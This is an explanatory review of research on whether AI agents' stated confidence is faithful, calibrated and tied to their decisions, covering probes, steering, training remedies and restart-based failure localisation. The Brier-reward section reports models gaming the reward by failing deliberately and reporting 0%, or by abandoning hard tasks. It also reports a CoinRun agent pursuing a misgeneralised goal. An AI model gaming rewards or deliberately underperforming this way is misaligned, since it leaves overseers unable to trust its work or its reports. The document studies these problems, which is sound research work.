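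Replacing sampling with token probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues describe those probabilities as another proxy, and the version that Gani and colleagues used has an arbitrary scale. It averages the negative log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, divides by 8 and caps the result at 1. Dividing by 10 instead would change the gap between confidence and decisiveness, and therefore the faithfulness score, even though the model stayed the same.

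The objection has less force if the developer wants to know what the agent would do on another run, because sampling at the agent's normal settings measures this directly, though with some error. If the true rate is 0.6, an estimate from ten samples is off by 12 percentage points on average, so even a model with perfect wording would score only about 0.88 on such answers. The objection holds if the developer instead wants to know what produced the action, because two agents could have the same spread of answers for different reasons, and an agent could learn to hedge without drawing on its own state. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that hedges whenever a question mentions something rare.

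It also matters whether the samples are compared on correctness or on agreement with each other. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The model was right either every time or never on 84.6% of them. On a separate set of questions, the number of right answers predicted correctness almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. But that count requires the answer key, and it isn't the same as intrinsic confidence, because it is zero whether ten wrong answers all agree or all differ.

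The small model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554 on that set, while a probe of its last layer reached 0.805. So its activations contained information about correctness that hardly affected its stated confidence.

### Separate internal directions

Comparing AUROCs can't establish whether a probe and a model's stated probabilities draw on the same internal state. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that a probe of a forecasting model and the model's stated probabilities both had an AUROC of about 0.76, although the probe was better calibrated. The two could have ranked the forecasts in the same way or made different ranking mistakes equally often.

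Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared the internal signals for accuracy and stated confidence in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times, without mentioning confidence, and measured how often it was right. Separately, they asked it to rate its chance of answering correctly, but not to solve the problem. They trained one linear probe to predict the success rate and another to predict the stated confidence, both from activations at the end of the prompt.

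The weights of a linear probe define the direction in which moving the activations changes the probe's output the most. Cosine similarity compares two directions. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between the accuracy and stated-confidence directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so moving the activations along one direction would barely affect the other probe's output.

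Two unrelated directions are usually close to orthogonal in a space with thousands of dimensions, so this finding means the signals are about as separate as chance would make them, not that they oppose each other. A model could spread the same information over several directions, which a comparison of two would miss. Miao and Ungar therefore found ten directions for each signal. Removing all ten accuracy directions left the stated-confidence probe with 96 to 99% of its explanatory power. Removing the ten stated-confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72 to 96%, so the separation was strong but not complete.

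Miao and Ungar also found that the prompt mattered. They contrasted the model's average activations at high and low confidence, and did the same for high and low accuracy. The similarity between the two contrasts reached 0.26 when the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also asked for a solution. They call this "reasoning contamination", but their published prompt asks for the rating before the solution, so the written reasoning may not be the cause. Even so, the result is a reason to test whether an agent gives better estimates when it does the task and rates its confidence in separate calls.

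Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have usable information about their accuracy but fail to express it. When they added a multiple of the stated-confidence direction to Llama's activations, its average stated confidence on mathematics problems moved from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. This shows that the direction affects the model's stated confidence, but not that it affects any other decision. They studied only small models answering questions, so the separation between accuracy information and stated confidence may not hold in larger models or in agents that use tools.

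### Kumaran's answer-then-commit experiment

In June 2026, Kumaran, in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether stated confidence has more to do with being right or with standing by an answer. The design follows experiments in which rodents make a choice and then decide whether to wait for the reward or give up. For language models it has three steps:

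1. The model answers a question, usually by picking one of several options. Kumaran records the probability it gives to that option, rescaled with the help of other questions so that it is better calibrated.
2. In a separate call, the model receives the question and its answer and rates how likely the answer is to be right. The main scale has ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt doesn't mention any later decision.
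3. In another call, the model again receives the question and its answer. It can commit, so that a fictitious user gets the answer, or abstain, so that the user gets "I don't know".

Kumaran used four models without extended reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) and four with it (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its thinking mode). The questions ranged from short factual ones to expert-level problems.

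Each confidence signal gets two AUROCs from the same answers. One measures how well it separates answers the model commits to from those it withholds, and the other how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran subtracts them:

decision–truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

In the models without extended reasoning, the gap for stated confidence ranged from 0.05 to 0.26 across the eight combinations of model and question set. The median was 0.13, compared with 0.02 for token probabilities. In the reasoning models, the gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16. Stated confidence thus predicted what the models would do with their answers better than it predicted whether the answers were right.

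A positive gap can arise even when confidence is nothing more than a perfectly calibrated estimate of correctness. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to half its answers and 40% to the rest, these figures match its success rates, and it commits only to the 80% answers. Confidence then predicts commitment with an AUROC of 1. It predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.71, because some of the 80% answers are wrong and some of the 40% answers are right. The gap is therefore 0.29.

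Kumaran addresses this with a residual analysis, which removes from one signal whatever a straight-line fit can predict from the other. Token probability best predicted correctness in the models without extended reasoning, so it stands in for the evidence behind the answer. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy version of that evidence, the part of it left over after the fit should predict neither outcome. The table gives the median AUROCs.

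| Signal | Abstention | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after removing the part that token probability predicts | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Token probability after removing the part that stated confidence predicts | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The remaining part of stated confidence still predicted abstention but predicted correctness no better than chance, while the remaining part of token probability predicted both. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence includes a readiness to commit that is separate from evidence about the answer.

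A mistaken estimate of correctness could also produce this pattern. Suppose a model overestimates its chances of being right on questions with familiar names, reports that estimate, and acts on it. Removing the part of the reported confidence that token probability predicts leaves the inflation, which affects whether the model commits but doesn't predict whether it is right. The analysis can't distinguish this error from a separate readiness to commit. It does show that something other than the available evidence of correctness affects the reported confidence and is correlated with the later decision.

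The reasoning models are harder to test because the probability of the final token captures little of the uncertainty in a long chain of reasoning. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare them. The decision–truth gap still appeared, but token probability was a much weaker stand-in for evidence in these models.

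Kumaran also tested whether Gemma 4's activations predicted its decision just after it had answered, before it was asked to commit or abstain. A linear probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with only 0.66. The two probes' directions were almost exactly orthogonal. The decision probe reached only 0.68 at the end of the question, before the model answered, so most of the signal appeared once the model had an answer to evaluate.

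The gap between 0.94 and 0.66 is less surprising given that the model makes the commit decision itself, from the same question and answer, whereas correctness depends on facts it may not have learned. The more informative result is that the answer alone was enough to produce a state so close to the later decision.

### Changing the state and watching the decision

A probe with an AUROC of 0.94 could still be detecting a by-product that has no effect on the decision. To test for an effect, Kumaran averaged Gemma 4's activations for answers with high stated confidence and subtracted the average for answers with low stated confidence. The difference is a direction associated with stated confidence. A similar calculation gave a direction for token probability. The two directions overlapped, so Kumaran removed the component along the token-probability direction from the stated-confidence direction.

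Kumaran then used activation steering, adding or subtracting the remaining direction while Gemma 4 was choosing whether to commit. Each push was equal to 12% of the length of the activation vector. Pushing towards low confidence made the model abstain more often on 200 test questions. Pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained only about 15% of the time without steering. The direction specific to token probability also shifted the decision.

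So a part of the model's state that varies with stated confidence, and not with token probability, can change what the model does. Kumaran proposes that the report and the decision both draw on a shared state, as a fuel gauge and an engine both depend on the tank, but does not argue that the stated figure causes the decision. The steering result comes from only one model because the two directions in Gemma 3 were too similar to separate.

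An earlier experiment had a much larger effect. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, steered Gemma 3 27B and moved its abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%. They built the steering direction from the difference between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so some of the effect may have come from acting directly on the option to abstain. A developer who repeats such a test should also steer in random directions with the same strength, because a large enough disturbance might change a decision regardless of what it represents.

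A confidence state may affect decisions without affecting them as a sensible rule would require. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining earns nothing. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, so it should answer only if p is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold rises from 9% when λ is 0.1 to 99% when λ is 100. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty over this range and found no significant change in the models' stated confidence or their decisions to answer. With high penalties, the models would have lost far fewer points by abstaining whenever their stated confidence was below the threshold.

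This is compatible with Kumaran's findings if models' threshold for committing to an answer doesn't change with numerical penalties. The threshold can change for other reasons. When Kumaran removed a warning to be careful from the prompt, GPT-4o's abstention rate on factual questions fell from 72% to 35%. The confidence figure alone would not have explained why GPT-4o answered under one prompt and abstained under the other.

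### A value estimate that did not choose the action

In reinforcement learning, a developer can often tell from an agent's design whether it uses a signal to choose actions. AlphaGo's search used the value network's output to compare moves. Many other agents have an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates value. The critic's estimates help adjust the actor during training, but the trained actor chooses every action without them.

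Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied such an agent in the platform game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. It had learned to reach the end skilfully but had not learned that the coin was the goal.

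They then used 950 images from different stages of the levels to check what the critic had learned. The value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. So the actor and the critic might both have learned to aim for the wall.

To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. If the actor had been seeking the places the critic valued most, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In a typical run, the value estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. But the agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to value being next to the wall.

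A display of the value estimate would show it rising as the agent approached the wall and falling once the agent had passed through it. The falling estimate had no part in choosing the next move, but a viewer could easily be misled into thinking that the agent was heading for the wall and overshot, or that it noticed a mistake and carried on anyway. The estimate does help explain the training, where the wall was a reliable sign of a nearby coin.

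To run the third test on an agent like this, a developer can replace the value estimate with zero at every step and replay the run with the same random choices. If the actor doesn't take the estimate as an input, it will make the same moves. Replacing the output of AlphaGo's value network with zero would change the results of its search. A display labelled "value" could look identical for both agents, but only AlphaGo's would reflect part of the decision process.

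### What a readiness to commit can explain

Miao and Ungar find that stated confidence is largely separate from the internal signal that best predicts correctness. Kumaran finds the same but draws a different conclusion. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has an estimate of its accuracy but fails to put it into words. Kumaran concludes that the words partly reflect another state, which helps determine whether the model will stand by its answer. On Kumaran's account, a figure of 85% reflects that state better than it reflects the model's estimate of its accuracy, so a label presenting it as that estimate is wrong.

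Readiness to commit is arguably a form of confidence, because it does some of what confidence does in people, such as governing whether they speak up or hold back. Kumaran accepts this, and notes that stated confidence still predicts correctness somewhat better than chance. The objection to calling it confidence is that the prompt asked how likely the answer was to be right. Users who read "85%" will take it as that likelihood, and may skip a check they would have made if the display had read "ready to proceed".

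How a developer can use a confidence figure when investigating unexpected behaviour depends on what the figure tracks. Suppose a coding agent edits reader.py without asking the user which dates they meant, and its log shows 85% confidence. If that figure tracks the agent's readiness to commit to an action, it helps explain why the agent went ahead instead of asking, but it would be weak evidence that reader.py was the right file. A probe trained on past successes may predict well whether the edit works, yet have no connection with the agent's decision to make it.

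The models Kumaran tested answered questions and then chose between two options, so the result may not carry over to an agent with many possible actions and feedback from its tools. A developer can run the behavioural part of the test on any agent that sometimes hands work to a person. The agent states its confidence in a separate call that doesn't mention the handover, and the developer calculates how well that confidence predicts handovers and success. The agent also has to finish the tasks it would have handed over, in a copy of the environment where mistakes do no harm, so that the developer can measure its success on them. If the stated confidence predicts handovers much better than success, the display should not present it as the chance that the work is right.

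## Training and prompting agents to report confidence better

A developer whose agent fails these tests can relabel its confidence figures or try to make the agent produce better ones. The table lists the main remedies, roughly in order of the resources they require, from least to most. In the table, "faithfulness" means only that the model's wording matches how consistently it repeats its answer.

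| Remedy | What it requires | Calibration | Discrimination | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrating the figure | Past runs with known outcomes | Improves | No change | Mixed results |
| Prompting for hedges | A system instruction | Not a target | Not a target | Improves |
| Fine-tuning on agreement among samples | The model's weights; about ten samples per question | Not a target | Not a target | Improves |
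| Fine-tuning on how many samples are right | The same, plus an answer key | Still needs recalibration | Improved in one small model | Untested |
| Reinforcement learning with a scoring rule | Many attempts with known outcomes | Improves | Improves, for agents mostly by ranking tasks | Untested |

### Recalibrating the figure

Temperature scaling, which *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes as widely used, divides the log-odds of each confidence figure c, ln(c / (1 − c)), by a constant T. The developer chooses the T that best fits past outcomes. With T = 2, 90% becomes 75% and 80% becomes 67%. The figures stay in the same order, so the AUROC does not change.

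Better calibration can make a confidence figure less faithful. If a coding agent names reader.py in all ten samples but is right in only half of such cases, a calibrated display would show 50%, while a display of the agent's consistency would show 100%.

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) measured how calibration methods affect cMFG, the faithfulness score. Temperature scaling raised it in eight of 16 combinations of model and question set, lowered it in five and left three unchanged. Two other methods that aim to match confidence to accuracy scored 0.10 to 0.29, compared with 0.51 to 0.62 for a plain request to express uncertainty.

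### Prompting for faithful hedges

The bug-finding prompt for coding agents aimed to reduce overconfidence, while the MetaFaith prompting method aims to improve faithfulness. Liu and colleagues first tested 16 models on ten sets of questions, from trivia to mathematics. When the models were not asked to express uncertainty, their average faithfulness scores (cMFG) ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best simple request for each model and question set, the averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.62.

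MetaFaith has a language model write a system instruction for the model that will answer. The most effective type of instruction describes an assistant that is good at judging what it knows, and it also gives examples of hedges. Liu and colleagues generated 20 versions of the instruction to check that the exact wording didn't matter. On questions about obscure facts, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with a simple request and 0.75 with MetaFaith, while Llama 3.1 70B rose from 0.53 to 0.72–0.74. Accuracy stayed about the same. Human judges preferred the MetaFaith responses to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

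Liu and colleagues' own test suggests that the description of self-knowledge matters less than the examples, although they call the description crucial. When they removed it and kept the hedges, both models still scored 0.68 or 0.69. The hedges alone accounted for about half of the gain in Gemini 2.0 Flash and more than half in the other three models tested.

A cMFG of 0.75 is no better than the score of "Hedger", the model that always sounds 50% sure. A developer who tries such a prompt should therefore also check that the agent hedges less when its samples agree more.

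### Fine-tuning on the model's own samples

Fine-tuning can teach a model to hedge without a special prompt. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, built the training data from the model's own answers:

1. Sample ten answers to each of 5,654 factual questions.
2. For each answer, calculate the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
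3. Turn that share into a phrase that people usually understand to mean about that probability. If six of the nine are compatible, for example, the share is 67% and the phrase is "likely".
4. Rewrite the answer to include the phrase, and train the model on the result.

No step of the method uses the correct answers. Generating the data took 15 hours, and training each model took about 2.5 hours on one processor. For three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, training raised cMFG from 0.52–0.53 to 0.71–0.79. Asking the original models to express uncertainty gave only 0.55–0.59. The gains carried over to two other sets of factual questions.

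Eikema and colleagues wanted to change how the model expresses uncertainty about its answers without changing the answers. They compared 20 samples per question from before and after training and found that the meaning changed little. Accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points compared with the original model under an ordinary prompt. But the original model was more accurate when asked to express uncertainty. With that prompt, it answered 48.0% of one question set correctly, compared with 41.4% after training.

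The trained wording can still mislead readers. The 13-billion-parameter model attached "impossible" or "almost impossible" to more than half of its answers to the test questions. One answer read "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us". Elsley was the model's top answer, but a reader could easily take the sentence as evidence against him. "My best guess is Elsley, but I'm not sure" would have been clearer.

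Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to report confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers were correct, from 5% if none were to 95% if all were. This target looks similar to Eikema and colleagues' but leads to very different reports. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, Cacioli's target would train it to report 5% confidence, while Eikema and colleagues' would train it to say "certain".

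Cacioli registered the plan in advance, including the results that would end the experiment. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 of 2,000 questions whose most common answer was right. On 1,000 new trivia questions, the AUROC of the stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, which met the plan's condition for stopping. The filter had removed almost every example of low confidence, and the model had learned to report 95% nearly every time.

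After seeing the first result, Cacioli decided to train on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets reached only 0.501, so the gain did not come just from practising the format. The model now reported only two confidence levels, 5% and 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it rated 5% and 77.1% of those it rated 95%, so the ECE was still about 0.18. Relabelling the two levels as 22% and 77% would remove most of that error.

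The second design also changed the model's answers. Accuracy was 49.7%, about as low as in the failed attempt, so training on wrong answers probably didn't cause the drop. Cacioli warns that the model may have learned to give answers that are easier to classify as right or wrong, rather than to judge its original answers better. Its stated confidence was still a worse guide than a probe of the original model, which had reached 0.805. The experiment covers one small model and one training run, and nobody has repeated it with the second design registered in advance.

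### Rewarding honest figures

Reinforcement learning can reward an agent for each confidence figure it states. Suppose the agent states confidence c and the outcome Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The Brier reward is 1 − (c − Y)². If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − c²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on c. It is zero when c = p and reduces the reward otherwise, so the agent does best by stating its true chance of success. Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules. A simpler reward, 1 − |c − Y|, does not have this property. When p is 0.7, the agent receives an average reward of 0.58 for stating 70% but 0.70 for stating 100%, so it learns to exaggerate.

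The Brier reward has a flaw if the agent can influence its probability of success, p. An agent that reports p accurately gets an average reward of 1 − p(1 − p), which is highest when success or failure is certain. It can therefore get a perfect score by failing on purpose and stating 0%. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the Brier reward alone, and its accuracy fell to almost zero.

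In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) avoid this by also rewarding success, using Y − (c − Y)². An agent that honestly reports its chance of success, p, then receives p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, which always rises with p. But if the Brier part counts double, the average is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5, so the agent does better by giving up on tasks it would probably fail. Tan and colleagues found this pattern on questions with some of the source text removed. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, double weighting reduced accuracy from 63% to 53% on the easiest questions and from 21% to 10% on the hardest. A developer who checked only calibration could miss this drop and think the agent had improved.

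Damani and colleagues used the balanced reward to train a 7-billion-parameter model on similar questions. The table compares the trained model with the same model before training and after ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers.

| | Before training | Correctness reward | Correctness and Brier reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| ECE | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
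| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| ECE on six other question sets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC on six other question sets | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The Brier reward improved both calibration and discrimination with little loss of accuracy. Prompting alone helped much less. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty first, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the Brier reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without that analysis. The Brier-trained model still sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers when they sampled the same question repeatedly, especially on unfamiliar question sets.

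### Training an agent on how its runs end

An agent's step can't always be marked right or wrong immediately, as an answer can, because it may be one of many reasonable ways to proceed. In the October 2026 study, the agent, again built on Qwen2.5-7B, chose an action at each step and then stated its confidence that the whole run would succeed. Hathidara therefore scored each stated confidence against the run's final outcome.

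Hathidara first trained the agent on recorded runs in ALFWorld, TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The table gives AUROCs on new recordings, pooled over all steps.

| Signal | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Predictor using only step depth and output length | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
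| Stated confidence after training, adjusted for depth and length | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Token entropy before training | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Token entropy after training | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

After training, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence came from successful runs about 4.3 times as often as the average step. But in ALFWorld and TextWorld, a predictor that ignored the agent's confidence did better. Training still added some information of its own, because the adjusted AUROC before training was between 0.48 and 0.53, about chance level. The WebShop figures are imprecise because the test data contained only about 20 successes.

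The exact scoring rule made little difference to how well confidence ranked the runs. In WebShop, six confidence rewards, including the improper rule 1 − |c − Y|, gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 without any confidence reward. A proper rule matters for calibration, but an agent trained with an improper one can still learn to report higher confidence on runs that succeed.

Before training, token entropy was the better signal, and low entropy predicted success. Training made the agent more certain of its wording in every environment, and its average entropy in ALFWorld fell to about a sixth of the earlier value. In TextWorld and WebShop, low entropy after training accompanied failure more often than success. A developer who had set an alarm based on the old agent's token entropy would need to retest it after training.

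### Foresight or task difficulty

Much of a high AUROC may again come from recognising which tasks are hard. Suppose an agent succeeds in eight of ten attempts at one task and two of ten at another, and always states 80% confidence on the first and 20% on the second. The pooled AUROC is 0.80. Within each task, the AUROC is only 0.5, because the agent states the same confidence for attempts that succeed and attempts that fail.

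Hathidara's protocol therefore supplements the pooled AUROC with the two figures given earlier for the untrained agent: the between-task AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks tasks, and the within-task AUROC, which measures how well it distinguishes attempts at the same task. It also includes a depth-matched AUROC, which compares attempts at the same task only at the same step number. This removes the effects of task difficulty and elapsed time, leaving only foresight about the attempt.

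Comparing attempts requires several attempts at the same task, so Hathidara also trained the agent live in ALFWorld, running six attempts at a time on each task. Four versions of the Brier reward raised the pooled AUROC over the first three steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. At the first step, before any feedback from the environment, it rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70.

After training, the agent recognised sooner which tasks it would fail, but it was no better at recognising which attempts at a given task would fail. Over the first three steps, the within-task AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards. On the tasks with both successes and failures before and after training, all four trained versions did slightly worse than the untrained agent, though with only seven to 13 such tasks the differences could be due to chance. None met the criterion for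 within-task improvement that Hathidara had fixed in advance.

In TextWorld, live training raised the within-task AUROC by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three. But the AUROC over those three steps was only 0.51, barely above the chance level of 0.5. A control rewarded for completing the task and for writing a confidence figure, but not for the figure's accuracy, scored 0.52.

In ALFWorld, training reduced the expected calibration error over all steps from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning to report low confidence. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 5.7% of steps that belonged to successful runs. That share was small because failed runs last longer. The agent's confidence was still useful for deciding when to let it proceed. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56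 to 66% belonged to successful runs, up from 49% before training. The agent completed about as many tasks as before.

*CALIBER* (2026) builds a similar distinction into the reward. It scores confidence stated before the reasoning against the success of a group of attempts, and confidence stated afterwards against the correctness of the particular answer. The second figure is more relevant to a developer investigating one bad run, but Hathidara's results suggest it is harder to train in agents.

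### Does post-training destroy calibration?

Some of this work may restore calibration that earlier training degraded. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are often well calibrated, and that the post-training that turns them into helpful assistants degrades their calibration. They say developers "just need to stop destroying it" and should publish calibration curves with each new model to make the loss visible.

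There is good evidence for part of this argument. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that when base models answer directly, how often they give an answer generally matches how often it is right, even in models with under a billion parameters. It also compared three versions of one Mistral model and found that post-training can break this match. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that rephrasing a question affected the chat version of Llama 2 more than the base version. Incentives may also contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Guessing therefore never scores worse than saying "I don't know".

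But this evidence is about the probabilities of answers, which can be well calibrated in a base model that is unable to report them. The untrained model in Damani and colleagues' table was a base model, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.53. Liu and colleagues likewise found that base versions of Qwen and Llama hedged slightly less faithfully than the versions trained to follow instructions. Base models also lost their calibration on mathematics when they reasoned before answering, as most agents do. Preserving a base model's calibration would help developers who read token probabilities or compare samples, but it would not by itself produce an agent that states its confidence well.

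Some of the overconfidence in instruction-tuned models may come from the chat format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies tested these models only in that format, so they couldn't separate its effect from that of the training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a finding that such models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. A developer could therefore try presenting the agent's own repair to it as a colleague's work before asking how likely the repair is to succeed.

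### When the report becomes a separate skill

A scoring rule rewards an agent when its reported confidence matches the outcome, whatever the agent bases that confidence on. An agent could earn the full reward by learning which kinds of task it usually fails, much as an observer could, while choosing its actions on some other basis. Its reports would then predict outcomes well without explaining much about why it acts as it does.

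Hathidara's agent shows how this could happen. At each step it writes its action before its confidence, and at the next step it sees its earlier actions and their results but not its earlier confidence. The stated confidence therefore can't influence any action in the run. Stated confidence and action might still depend on the same internal state, but in WebShop they diverged during training, as stated confidence became a better predictor of success and token entropy became a worse one.

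Damani and colleagues, however, suggest that a model trained both to solve problems and to judge its solutions can reuse the representations it forms while solving when it judges. That might explain why its confidence carried over to new question sets better than a separate classifier's did. But it doesn't show that the model uses the same representations to decide what to do.

The steering test can help show whether confidence training has separated a particular agent's reported confidence from its decisions to hand work to a person. The developer runs the test before and after training and counts how often the agent hands over its work. If steering towards high confidence changes how often this happens before training, but changes only the reported confidence afterwards, training has probably separated the two.

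## Using confidence to find the cause of unexpected behaviour

After a run has gone wrong, a developer can use the agent's confidence to form a guess about where and why it failed, and then test the guess by running the agent again. The work has four stages:

1. Line the signal up with the trajectory. For each step, note what the agent observed, what it did, and how confident it was before and after.
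2. Mark every fall in confidence. Also mark the places where confidence should have fallen but didn't, such as a step that returned an error message. Compare each mark with the same step of normal runs, because confidence often falls in runs that succeed.
3. Write down a hypothesis that names a step and a cause and makes a prediction. "The agent never opened settings.py, and it would usually succeed if it did" can turn out to be false. "The agent was confused" can't.
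4. Restart the agent several times from just before and just after the suspected step, changing nothing, to check whether the agent lost the task there. Then remove the suspected cause and restart again.

The last stage is possible only if the developer can restore the files, the conversation and anything else the agent depends on to their state at that step.

### An example with invented numbers

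Suppose the coding agent from the earlier examples has to find out why payments from 3 April appear under 4 March, and the fault is in settings.py. After every step, the developer asks the agent how confident it is that the whole repair will succeed. The run fails, and the developer then restarts the agent 20 times from each point where they asked. All the numbers below are invented.

| Step | What the agent does | Stated confidence afterwards | Successes in 20 restarts |
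|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Receives the complaint | 80% | 14 |
| 1 | Searches the code for "date" | 80% | 14 |
| 2 | Reads reader.py and decides that the fault is there | 85% | 3 |
| 3 | Edits reader.py | 85% | 2 |
| 4 | Runs the tests, two of which fail | 40% | 2 |
| 5 | Edits reader.py again | 35% | 1 |
| 6 | Submits the repair, which is wrong | 30% | 0 |

The success rate in the last column is the prefix value, the measured chance of success when the agent restarts from a given step of a recorded trajectory. If h_t is the history of the run up to step t, then

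V(h_t) = P(success | h_t, remaining steps)

drop at step t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t)

In a failed run, the drops in success rate add up to the rate at the start, which is 70% here. Step 2 accounts for 55 of those 70 points, so the restarts show that the agent lost the task there. Its stated confidence rose at that step and fell only at step 4, so the display shows when the agent noticed a problem. The drop from three successes to two at step 3 could easily be chance.

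The restarts don't explain why step 2 caused the failures. The developer suspects that the agent settled on reader.py too early, so they restart it after step 2 with an added sentence, "Check the date format in settings.py". With this sentence, 15 of 20 runs succeed, compared with only 4 of 20 when the added sentence is "Check your work so far". This suggests that the agent needed to look at settings.py, and that an interruption alone would not have helped.

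### Where real agents lost the task

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (October 2026), Shen, Tang and colleagues made this measurement on 150 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They ran each of two agents, built on the open-weight models Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, eight times on every task. They then studied failed runs on tasks that the agent had solved two to six times. On a task that an agent never solves, the prefix value is near zero from the start, so no step can lower it.

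To restore each state, the researchers re-ran the recorded commands and compared the results with the log. They dropped about a quarter of the runs because some command gave a different output the second time. That left 47 failed runs of the larger agent and 60 of the smaller. They restarted each run of the larger agent 331 times on average, most often where the success rate seemed to fall.

Shen and colleagues also asked four AI judges, all OpenAI models, to name the earliest mistake in each failed run. For the larger agent, the judges gave 162 labels, and in 107 of them (66%) the success rate did not drop at the labelled step. Only seven marked the step where the success rate dropped most. For the smaller agent, 63% of labels marked a step where the success rate did not drop. The two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs.

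In one run, all four judges missed the drop. The agent had to fix the spacing of subfigures in matplotlib, a plotting library. At step 5 it read the right part of the code, and nine of 32 restarts from there succeeded. At step 6 it searched for a different part, assuming the spacing code was there, and none of 32 restarts succeeded. The search itself was harmless, but by then the agent had adopted the wrong idea. Three judges marked step 17, where the agent stated that idea in full. The fourth marked step 49, a test run that passed.

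In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first edit, usually at a step where the agent only read something.

A step can be faulty without lowering the agent's chances, so the 66% is not the share of labels that point at faultless steps. Of the 162 labels, 43 came after the agent's chances had already collapsed for good and could hardly drop further. Others marked an early step that looked wrong but from which the agent could recover. A mistake that the agent makes in nearly every run also causes no drop, because the restarts from earlier steps already include it. Finally, with 16 restarts on each side of a label, a true fall from 30% to 20% would appear as no fall about a third of the time by chance.

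### What a "first error" can mean

In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss, so no one step could reasonably be called the cause of the failure. Even hundreds of restarts were not always enough to identify the largest drop. When Shen and colleagues simulated their method on the measured curves, it found the exact step 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time.

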